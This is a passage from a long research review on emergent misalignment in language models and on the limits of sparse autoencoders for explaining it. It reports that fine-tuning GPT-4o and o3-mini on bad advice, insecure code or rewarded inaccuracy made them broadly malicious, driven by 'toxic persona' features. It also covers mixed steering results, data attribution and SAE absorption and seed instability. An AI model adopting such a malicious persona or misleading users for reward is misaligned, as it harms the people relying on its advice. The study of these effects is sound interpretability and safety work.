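In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and on eight kinds of bad advice, including legal, medical and financial advice. Each set had about 6,000 examples. They then gave the models 44 prompts that leave room for a harmful answer, such as a request for ways to make money quickly. Training on incorrect answers made the models broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not.

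To find out what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o as it processed pre-training text. They steered with each of the 1,000 features whose average activation on the 44 prompts had risen most after fine-tuning, and kept the ten that changed misalignment most without making more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.

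The strongest of the ten features ranked tenth by increase in activation. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. In pre-training text, it fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also fires on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a role. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made 57 per cent of the answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

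Wang and colleagues also tested the models for particular kinds of misbehaviour, and here steering reproduced only part of what fine-tuning had done:

| Model | Misaligned overall | Illegal recommendations | Factual errors | Satirical or absurd answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Steered with "toxic persona" | 57% | 54% | 0% | 1% |
| Steered with "sarcasm in fiction" | 23% | 78% | 18% | 59% |
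| Fine-tuned on subtly wrong health advice | 60% | 84% | 83% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 20% | 14% | 12% | 2% |

The toxic persona feature nearly matches the health-advice model on overall misalignment but produces no factual errors, and none of the ten features raises factual errors above 22 per cent. No single feature has the same profile as any of the fine-tuned models. The top-ranked feature also depends on the search method. When Dupre la Tour and Mossing later ranked features by attribution, their "provocative" feature came first. Wang and colleagues say their understanding of how the features relate to the behaviour is limited, and suggest that improving it may require analysing the model's circuits.

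### The assistant features that weaken

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Dupre la Tour used the same SAE to examine the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Many of those that could restore good behaviour were related to explaining, advising or answering questions.

The feature that had weakened most was also the best at restoring alignment. Adding it back cut misalignment to below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, and less than 1 per cent of answers were incoherent. The other restoring features all increased incoherence. In chat data, this feature fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and no other feature in the dictionary fires more strongly there. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

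Subtracting assistant features from the original GPT-4o often did little to make it misaligned, whereas adding the toxic persona feature produces misalignment and subtracting it reduces misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it. Just as aspirin can relieve a headache that a lack of aspirin did not cause, adding a feature can remove misalignment even if losing that feature would not have been enough to produce it.

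### The persona account of the origin

Wang and colleagues also tentatively explain why bad advice has this effect. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. When fine-tuning rewards bad advice, strengthening a malicious character makes that advice more probable and so lowers the training loss. But the character also has other habits, which then appear in answers on every subject.

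Several of their results fit this account. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the top 100. The persona features therefore become more active on the training task. Fine-tuning on bad advice also had a similar effect on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so the misalignment does not simply come from undoing safety training.

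Another possible origin was the wording of the training answers. A language model had written them after being told to give bad advice, so they might have contained traces of a malicious author. Wang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model wrote its own answers, and a grader gave high scores to inaccurate ones. Misalignment still emerged, even though a score contains far less information than a written answer. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

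If the toxic persona feature became stronger because it makes wrong answers more probable, we would expect steering with it to produce some factual errors, but it produced none. This may be because the factual questions differ from the training questions, because bad advice can be harmful without being false, or because the sarcastic features produce the errors instead. A more direct test would be to steer the original model with each feature and measure whether the training answers become more probable.

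Even if the account is right, finding a persona feature in the finished model doesn't explain why training strengthened a general character. The model could also have lowered its loss through a narrower change, such as learning to give bad advice only about cars.

### Why the general solution wins

To study the alternative, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, trained models to misbehave on one subject only, which proved difficult. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions and bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical ones. Mixing in enough good advice on other subjects to eliminate the general misalignment also reduced the rate of bad medical advice to less than 5 per cent.

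They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training objective:

loss = (error on bad medical advice) + β × (change in predictions on other subjects)

The second term, weighted by β, is a KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities depart from the original model's. With a large enough β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model can therefore represent a narrow solution.

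Next they compared the narrow solution with the general one. To measure efficiency, they scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually with a smaller change to the model. To measure stability, they mixed noise into each solution x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

Here y is noise orthogonal to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution's loss rose more at every noise level. When the penalty was removed and training continued, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

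The lower loss is weak evidence on its own, because the general solution came from minimising only the medical error, while the narrow one came from minimising that error plus a penalty. If both searches succeed completely, the first can't end with a higher medical error than the second. The return to general misalignment is more informative, because it shows that ordinary training moves away from the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule on one narrow task to look for other solutions where training might settle. They found no strong run that was better aligned on general questions at a similar or lower training loss.

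One hypothesis for why general malice fits medical data better than malice confined to medicine is that a narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and rare failures of that test raise its loss sharply. If the general model gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.5, its average loss, the mean negative natural logarithm of the probability, is 0.69. If the narrow model gives a probability of 0.6 to 95 per cent of the answers but 0.001 to the 5 per cent where its test fails, its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.83. However, language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so it is unclear why the test would fail even that often.

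These experiments compare whole changes to the model, some as simple as one vector added at one layer, and need no SAE. They go further than the persona features towards explaining why narrow training has broad effects, but the explanation depends on the model already having an efficient way to represent general misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found that the general misalignment direction influences the model more on pre-training text than the narrow direction does, but how pre-training produced the general direction remains unexplained.

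### Neighbouring features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) give another account, based on superposition, in *Understanding emergent misalignment via feature superposition geometry*. They propose that training on bad advice strengthens features that lie close to those for harmful behaviour, and so strengthens the harmful ones too.

Let d₁ be the direction of a feature for bad advice and d₂ the direction of a feature for malice, both of length 1. If fine-tuning adds α d₁ to the model's activations, the reading along d₂ rises by α(d₁·d₂). With α = 5 and an inner product of 0.3, it rises by 1.5, although no training example required malice. If the inner product were zero, the reading would not change.

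Minegishi and colleagues used this idea to filter training data, removing the examples closest to the harmful features, and misalignment fell by 34.5 per cent. This account of the origin depends on SAE features more than the others do, because it explains misalignment by the distances between features. If another dictionary divided the same activity differently, those distances could change. The filtering result is also compatible with other accounts, since the examples closest to harmful features may be the worst examples, and removing them should reduce misalignment whatever its mechanism.

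The features may overlap by accident, because the model has more concepts than dimensions, or because people who give reckless advice in pre-training text often behave badly in other ways too. Accidental overlaps should differ from one model to another, yet emergent misalignment takes a similar form in several model families. This favours the second explanation, in which the overlap reflects a pattern the model learned from text and the behaviour again originates in pre-training.

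Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, found a related pattern in the weights without using an SAE dictionary. Fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changed the weights in similar directions, and blending the weights of two of these fine-tuned models produced a model that was still harmful. They conclude that fine-tuning on any of these tasks changes the weights along the same set of directions.

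### How much depends on the training data

That conclusion may hold only for similar datasets. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. In the open model Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The average for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, so those directions were practically unrelated.

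Olmo fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.30 per cent, but ablating the one found in the insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.28 per cent. Researchers who had studied only advice datasets could have mistaken a direction that such datasets share for the general mechanism of emergent misalignment.

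Format also affects misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The code versions produced less misalignment in every model and dataset they tried, by 52.5 per cent on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to answer length. A few good examples at first seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, much as Wang and colleagues had found with GPT-4o, but most of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad examples. Once the lengths were matched, the models could be repeatedly misaligned and realigned. The paper also reports only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

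Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. They measured resemblance in the model before fine-tuning, as the distance between its activity on a test prompt and its average activity on the training prompts. The greater this distance, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method predicts, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each model. But Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning predicts its alignment scores afterwards.

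Neither result uses SAE features, and Li and colleagues present theirs as evidence against the persona account. They argue that if fine-tuning switched the model to an evil character, its answers should look like those of a model told to be evil. In four models told to be evil, distance from the training data had an average correlation of −0.08 with evil answers, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the correlation varied considerably between models. In Olmo, it was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the test did not distinguish the two cases in that model.

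The distance result is evidence against a wholesale change of character, but it doesn't rule out a persona feature that activates more strongly on prompts closer to the training data. In that case, the feature would produce the misalignment, and a prompt's similarity to the training data would determine whether it appears. Distance alone also can't explain why the model generalises from bad advice to malice rather than, say, incompetence.

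### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Data attribution approaches the origin from the other end, by asking which training examples produced the behaviour. The classical tool is the influence function. Let φ be a measure of the behaviour and L(z) the loss on training example z. The effect on φ of giving z slightly more weight in training is approximately

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the example z changes with the model's weights. The matrix H describes the curvature of the total loss, and its inverse H⁻¹ converts ∇L(z) into an expected change in the weights. The gradient ∇φ then converts that change into an effect on the behaviour.

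φ is usually the loss on one particular answer, which tends to pick out training examples that share the answer's words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's activity along a chosen direction, such as a probe or an SAE feature, to estimate which examples strengthen a concept. The main tests use persona vectors, which are the difference between a model's average activity when it shows a trait and when it does not.

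The researchers tested the method on datasets of political opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics, each half good and half bad. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another model grade how evil its answers were. Removing these examples made the answers substantially less evil. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model more evil than training on the whole set. For insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to roughly 10 out of 100.

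Retraining provides direct causal evidence about a behaviour's origin, which steering a finished model cannot. It shows which training examples matter but not why. Some mathematics examples make a model more evil even though the only thing wrong with them is an arithmetic mistake. A method that needs less compute, scoring each example by its activity along the persona vector, sometimes failed completely to find these examples. Their effect comes from how they change the weights, so a search for evil-looking content can miss it.

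SAE features had a smaller part in these experiments, where Kowal and colleagues mainly used them to sort training examples into groups with readable labels. When a model fine-tuned on bad opinions was asked about revenge, the most influential group had a label about slavery and race relations. Removing whole groups ranked this way also reduced the trait more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence functions. The labels make the influential data easier to describe, but they do not explain how a bigoted opinion leads to advice about weapons.

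Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, rely on features more heavily, in a study of refusal. They chose 75 SAE features from a small Llama model and fitted a linear formula that predicts how strongly the model tends to refuse a prompt. The formula's weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where X holds the feature activations on a set of test prompts, Y holds the model's tendency to refuse each one, and λ keeps the weights from growing too large. They then simulated one training step on each of 200 examples. A step can alter W by changing the features (X) or by changing the refusals (Y), and the method estimates each part separately. It can therefore flag a training example whose main effect falls on a feature that nobody meant to change. Retraining without such examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

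The formula is the weak point. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusal correctly 69.6 per cent of the time, when always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0. It did better on a balanced set of harmful prompts, where it scored 63.9 per cent and guessing would have scored 50. Habibi and colleagues therefore treat it as a rough substitute for the model's decision process. Attributing a change to one of the formula's weights explains a change in the substitute, which may not match a change in the model.

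### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

The influence of single examples is harder to define in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on answers it wrote itself. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues study whole traits instead. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which pressures in training make a trait more common. They use it to predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what will earn a reward.

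Training in many environments can favour a strategy that works everywhere over a trick that works in only one. Suppose training consists of 10,000 updates. If they all happen in one environment, a trick that works only there can gain from all of them. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, the same trick can gain from only 100 updates, while a strategy that works everywhere can still gain from all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a mathematical toy model, where reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is diverse enough.

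The framework deals with how often traits occur, so it doesn't require an SAE. It might help explain the o3-mini result, because a general disposition to mislead could earn reward on every question, whereas a particular falsehood could earn it on only one. This explanation is an extrapolation. The framework's predictions about reinforcement learning also may not apply to most experiments on emergent misalignment, which use supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers.

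### Leftovers of training

Saphra objects more generally to explanations based only on finished models. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, she compares them to accounts of animal traits from before the theory of evolution. Some structures in a model may have had a use earlier in training and remain without one, like the human tailbone. A researcher who sees only the end of training can mistake them for working parts.

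Saphra's best example comes from image classifiers, many of which have neurons that respond very strongly to one class of image, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though their selectivity makes them seem necessary to the network. Saphra doesn't think that causal experiments at the end of training are enough to avoid such mistakes. Shutting off a neuron that isn't specialised for French may still ruin a model's French, because the neuron interacts strongly with many other parts of the model.

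She also concedes that some claims need no training history, such as the claim that a neuron activates when a certain property is present, or that a kind of information is available within a model. Causal claims require interventions, and watching a model train cannot replace them. She proposes repeating an analysis at several points in training to check whether the interpretation still makes sense.

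Subtracting the toxic persona feature from misaligned models reduces their misalignment, which suggests that the feature has a current role and is not a leftover. Saphra also recommends checking whether structure and behaviour occur together across many training runs. They do here, across nine subjects and several random seeds. However, all of those runs started from the same GPT-4o model, so they varied the fine-tuning but not the pre-training.

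The evidence is less clear for her suggestion that a structure and its function should arise together. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, but misalignment appeared only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature may have to pass some threshold before the model's answers change, or other changes may have to accompany it. Either way, an increase in the feature's activity is not enough to produce the behaviour, although it may be useful as an early warning.

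Fine-tuning is also only the most recent part of the model's training. The SAE learned the toxic persona feature from the model's activations on pre-training text, so both the feature and whatever links bad advice to malice probably originated in pre-training. Studying how they formed would require copies of the model saved during pre-training. Some open models, such as Pythia, include these copies, but Saphra notes that companies rarely release them, even when they allow some access to a model's internals.

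## What the dictionary splits, duplicates and leaves out

Training rewards an SAE for accurate and sparse reconstruction, and a dictionary can achieve both while dividing concepts differently from the model. For example, it may split one signal among several features. If a researcher ablates a flattery feature and the model keeps flattering, the ablation may have removed only part of the signal, so the result does not establish that the model has a second route to the same behaviour.

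### One signal in three features

Suppose a model represents flattery along a single direction, the first of four coordinates, and flatters whenever that coordinate is above 5. The dictionary has no feature for flattery alone. It has three features that each combine flattery with something else: a warm tone, (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0); exclamation marks, (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0); and remarks about the user, (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8). On one prompt, all three fire at 5, and their sum is

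5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) = (9, 4, 4, 4)

Three features each supply 3 of the 9 units of the flattery signal. Ablating one leaves 6 units, so the model still flatters. Ablating two leaves 3, and the flattery stops. Each feature looks as if it had a backup, although the model has only one representation of flattery and no later layer has compensated for the loss. Removing the whole component along the first coordinate would eliminate all 9 units.

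The division also distorts rankings. If features are scored in proportion to their effects, each of these features scores 3, and an unrelated feature with an effect of 4 ranks above all of them. Ablating features in groups would correct both mistakes, but the researcher first has to work out which features belong together.

### Splitting and absorption

As researchers give an SAE more features, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones, so a feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a simple case in an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, where one feature fired on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this splitting necessarily a problem, because both features are easy to identify. But a researcher who found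 and ablated only the lower-case feature would leave the capital "L" feature in place.

Absorption is harder to notice because a general feature keeps a plausible label but stops firing on some of the cases the label covers, where more specific features fire instead. This happens because it reduces the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the activations. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The token "short" then contributes p + c. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary that replaces c with the combined direction (p + c)/√2 needs only one activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, and reconstructs the token equally well. Since "short" always starts with S, the combined direction causes no errors elsewhere. Training therefore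 favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" feature stays off for "short".

Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy experiment with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, the specific one, occur only alongside another, the general one. The SAE merged the general feature's direction into the specific one's and learned to switch the general feature off whenever the specific one occurred.

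The researchers then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B as it named the first letters of words. One feature appeared to detect words starting with S but didn't fire on "short", where a feature for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the signal as the main feature usually does. Ablating it affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating the rest had no significant effect, so the model was relying on the absorbed "starts with S" component.

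"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found it more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. The paper's count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main features were completely off and one other feature had by far the largest effect.

A researcher who ablated the "starts with S" feature on the token "short" would see no change, because the feature was already off, and might conclude that the model had another way to spell the word. Such gaps are easy to find in spelling because every word has a known first letter. Nobody has comparable labels for deception, so similar gaps in a deception feature could go unnoticed for a long time.

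### Features with nearly the same direction

A dictionary can also contain several features that point in almost the same direction. The sparsity penalty discourages such duplicates if they fire on the same inputs, because a single feature could replace them and incur a lower penalty. If they fire on different inputs, only one is active at a time, so the penalty does not discourage them.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured duplication in more than 600 SAEs. It ranked features by dominance, the average share of an input's total activation that a feature supplies, and counted two features as redundant if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so redundant features need not be nearly identical. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners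 as the average active feature. Duplication is therefore more common among the features that supply most of the activation, which are also likely to appear in explanations for that reason.

The labels of these dominant features were also slightly less accurate. Zhang and Wang gave a language model a feature's description and asked it to rank three passages by how strongly they activated the feature. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 per cent of the time for the rest. Random guessing would succeed about 17 per cent of the time.

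Two features in an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M fired in different contexts but had similar effects on the output. The first fired on "the" and the second on possessives such as "whose". In one sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Their cosine similarity was 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations at places where neither feature was active, both additions made the word "aim" more probable, by similar amounts.

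Of the pairs of features with similar directions, 21.5 per cent fired in largely separate places, a pattern Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In another 15.3 per cent, one feature fired mostly where the other did, which is compatible with absorption. Sharding can make an ablation study misleading even if the ablation works on every prompt tested. If those prompts all activate the same feature of a pair, the behaviour may return on prompts that activate the other, without any change in how the model produces it.

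### Whether another seed gives the same features

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. If a dictionary's divisions came from the model, SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds should learn the same features. Earlier work by Paulo and Belrose found that they learn substantially different ones. That comparison used the features' directions, but two features with the same direction can fire on different inputs, so comparing directions does not show whether the features have the same effects.

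Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects directly, using two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. Li trained five SAEs in each setting and matched their features one to one so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Li then ablated a feature and, in a separate run, its match from another seed. If δ is the first change in the encoder's output and δ′ the second, the error is

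ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over the same images. Li counted the ablation as carrying over if ε was at most 0.25. A match whose effect has the same direction but half the size scores exactly 0.25 and just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Features in each SAE | Ablations that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
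| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

Li developed the test on the third of these settings and evaluated it on the other three. Halving the number of dictionary features for layer 11 of DINOv2 raised the share from 41 to 70 per cent, so the size of the dictionary seems to cause part of the disagreement between seeds.

None of the ablations carried over to SAEs whose directions Li had fixed at random values, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, so the successful matches are not coincidences. But even in the best setting, only 368 of the 640 sampled features had matches that passed in all four other SAEs. A researcher who names one feature as the cause of a behaviour usually has only one SAE, and can't tell from it whether that feature would reappear in others.

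Concept splitting accounts for few of the failed ablations when an SAE is retrained with a new seed, at least in the vision encoders Li tested. If the new seed had only split the same concept into different pieces, adding the pieces together should restore the original effect. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE to the original feature's contribution, but successful ablations rose only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560 pairs in the first setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the last. Language models might behave differently.

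Other researchers have found more stability in groups of features than in single ones. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite evidence from Lan and others that features from different SAEs span similar spaces, even across language models. They also cite Gerasimov and others, who found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear. On this view, different SAEs recover the same important subspaces of activity but represent them with different feature directions. This supports using SAEs to find such subspaces, but it is less help in explaining a behaviour by one named feature, because the name refers to a single direction and those directions differ between SAEs.

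### What more data can fix

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether training on more data makes features reproducible. They trained SAEs on samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the reference SAE, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

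| SAE type, Gemma-2-2B | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs instead of a fixed number per input. With 25 million vectors, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but most features were still different. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that two SAEs have found the same features. More data didn't consistently reduce absorption or improve the labels.

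The matches that failed the strict test could differ in meaning. In one pair with moderately similar directions, the feature from the smaller sample responded to medical topics, while its match in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

The rise from 2 to 29 per cent is encouraging, but it measures agreement with only one SAE. Two SAEs trained on 500 million vectors from different seeds might still disagree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that as the full data and a smaller random sample both grow, SAEs trained on them converge on the same features if four conditions hold. The SAEs must share a training objective, their losses on the samples must approach the same long-run average, training must come close to the lowest possible loss, and only one set of features may achieve that loss. More data reduces sampling error, but it cannot distinguish between two different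 dictionaries that fit the model's activity equally well.

### Random dictionaries and random networks

Researchers often defend an SAE by citing good reconstruction, readable labels and successful edits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE needs to learn real features to score well on these measures. They trained three restricted versions of several SAE types on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In the first, the feature directions were fixed at random values. In the second, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's directions were fixed at random values, which largely determined which inputs could activate each feature.

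The version with limited movement came close to normal SAEs on every measure. For one SAE type, it explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent after full training. For another, a language model given the features' labels identified which passages activated them with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90. The limited version also matched or beat normal SAEs on RAVEL, which tests whether editing features can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak.

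This baseline is less random than it sounds, because training can still align its directions substantially with a concept. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction can still reach about 0.6 with a concept direction at right angles to that start.

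The versions with fully frozen parts are a stricter test, and they did worse. They explained only 58 and 60 per cent of the variance and scored roughly 0.6 on RAVEL, compared with about 0.73 for normal SAEs. But even with random directions, the single best feature for detecting a concept had an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in a normal SAE. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match a concept by chance. An SAE with random directions can also learn when each feature should fire, and a label made from top passages depends only on when the feature fires. Readable labels are therefore weak evidence that the directions correspond to anything in the model.

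Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs themselves. A new type of SAE would have stronger evidence in its favour if it clearly beat the frozen versions.

A related test randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and then used them to identify the tokens that activated each feature. In the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The labels were close to useless in a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding.

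A random network can't predict text, so its features can't explain any skill at it. The features probably get readable labels because language is sparse. Most words are absent from most passages, and a random network may preserve enough of this pattern for an SAE to find features that fire on particular words.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that favours SAEs, although the average label score does not show it. In trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that fires on many different expressions of an idea is therefore better evidence of something the model learned than a feature that fires on one word.

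### When an SAE can recover the true features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activity from a known list of features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 active at a time. They set each SAE's total number of features, and the number active at a time, to match.

Recovering 3,200 true features from 100 dimensions is hard because their directions overlap. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have an inner product with a magnitude of about 0.1. With 20 features active, these overlaps typically give an absent feature a false reading of about 0.45. About 40 absent features would read above 1, about the strength of a feature that is present. Yet when all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the data contained enough information to identify them.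 Three other types of SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 had a close match.

In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. TopK SAEs recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The SAEs mostly found the most common features, because those contribute most to the reconstruction. An explanation of a rare behaviour may therefore depend on the features that an SAE is least likely to find.

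Cui, Zhang and colleagues explain such failures theoretically in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They derive the best solution for a standard SAE under superposition and show that it recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. Otherwise some features shrink and others vanish. The triangle of three concepts in two dimensions fails in the same way when more than one concept is present. They propose giving less weight in training to dimensions that mix several concepts, which improved recovery in their tests.

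An SAE can fail to recover the underlying features even when they are sparse. In Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, the features were sparse and at right angles to each other, but the SAE merged two of them because one never occurred without the other. Many ordinary concepts have this relationship; every poodle, for example, is a dog. A sparsity penalty favours dividing such concepts incorrectly, even with unlimited data.

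### What the reconstruction error does

The reconstruction error passes to later layers with the rest of the activity, so it can affect the output even though it has no label. In the first section's toy case, a quarter of the legal signal survived ablation because it was in the reconstruction error. If that quarter were enough to produce the behaviour, the model would again appear to have a backup.

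GPT-4 performed worse when researchers discarded the SAE's reconstruction error, which could have two causes. The error may contain concepts that the dictionary lacks, or the reconstruction may be an unnatural vector that later layers handle badly, in which case the error helps by making the vector natural again. Copying only the error from one prompt into another can help to distinguish these causes. If the error contains information about the prompt it came from, the output should move towards the answer for that prompt.

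Preliminary experiments of this kind with Gemma-2-2B used sentences in which the verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. Copying the error moved the model towards the other form of the verb, so the error seems to contain some prompt-specific information. In the same task, removing the errors from the residual stream did much more damage than removing those from the attention and MLP layers. Both causes could still contribute to that damage.

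A larger dictionary might capture some of the missing concepts, but probably not all. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Engels and others showing that part of the error doesn't break down into linear features, the only kind a standard SAE can represent. The error also tends to grow on unfamiliar inputs, where researchers may most need an explanation.

These problems limit what researchers can conclude from clamping a feature (holding it at a fixed value). Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that suppressed behaviour could return while the chosen features stayed clamped, mostly through the reconstruction error.

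### The return to neurons

Splitting, absorption and dependence on the seed all come from training a second network to describe the first. Researchers accepted these drawbacks because they thought a model's own neurons were too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Several groups challenged that view in 2026.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and used them to trace the steps behind particular outputs. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued more broadly, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers can study networks directly instead of first decomposing them with an SAE. Cammarata revisits InceptionV1, an image classifier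 that supplied much of the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable, but in later networks with improved architectures and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

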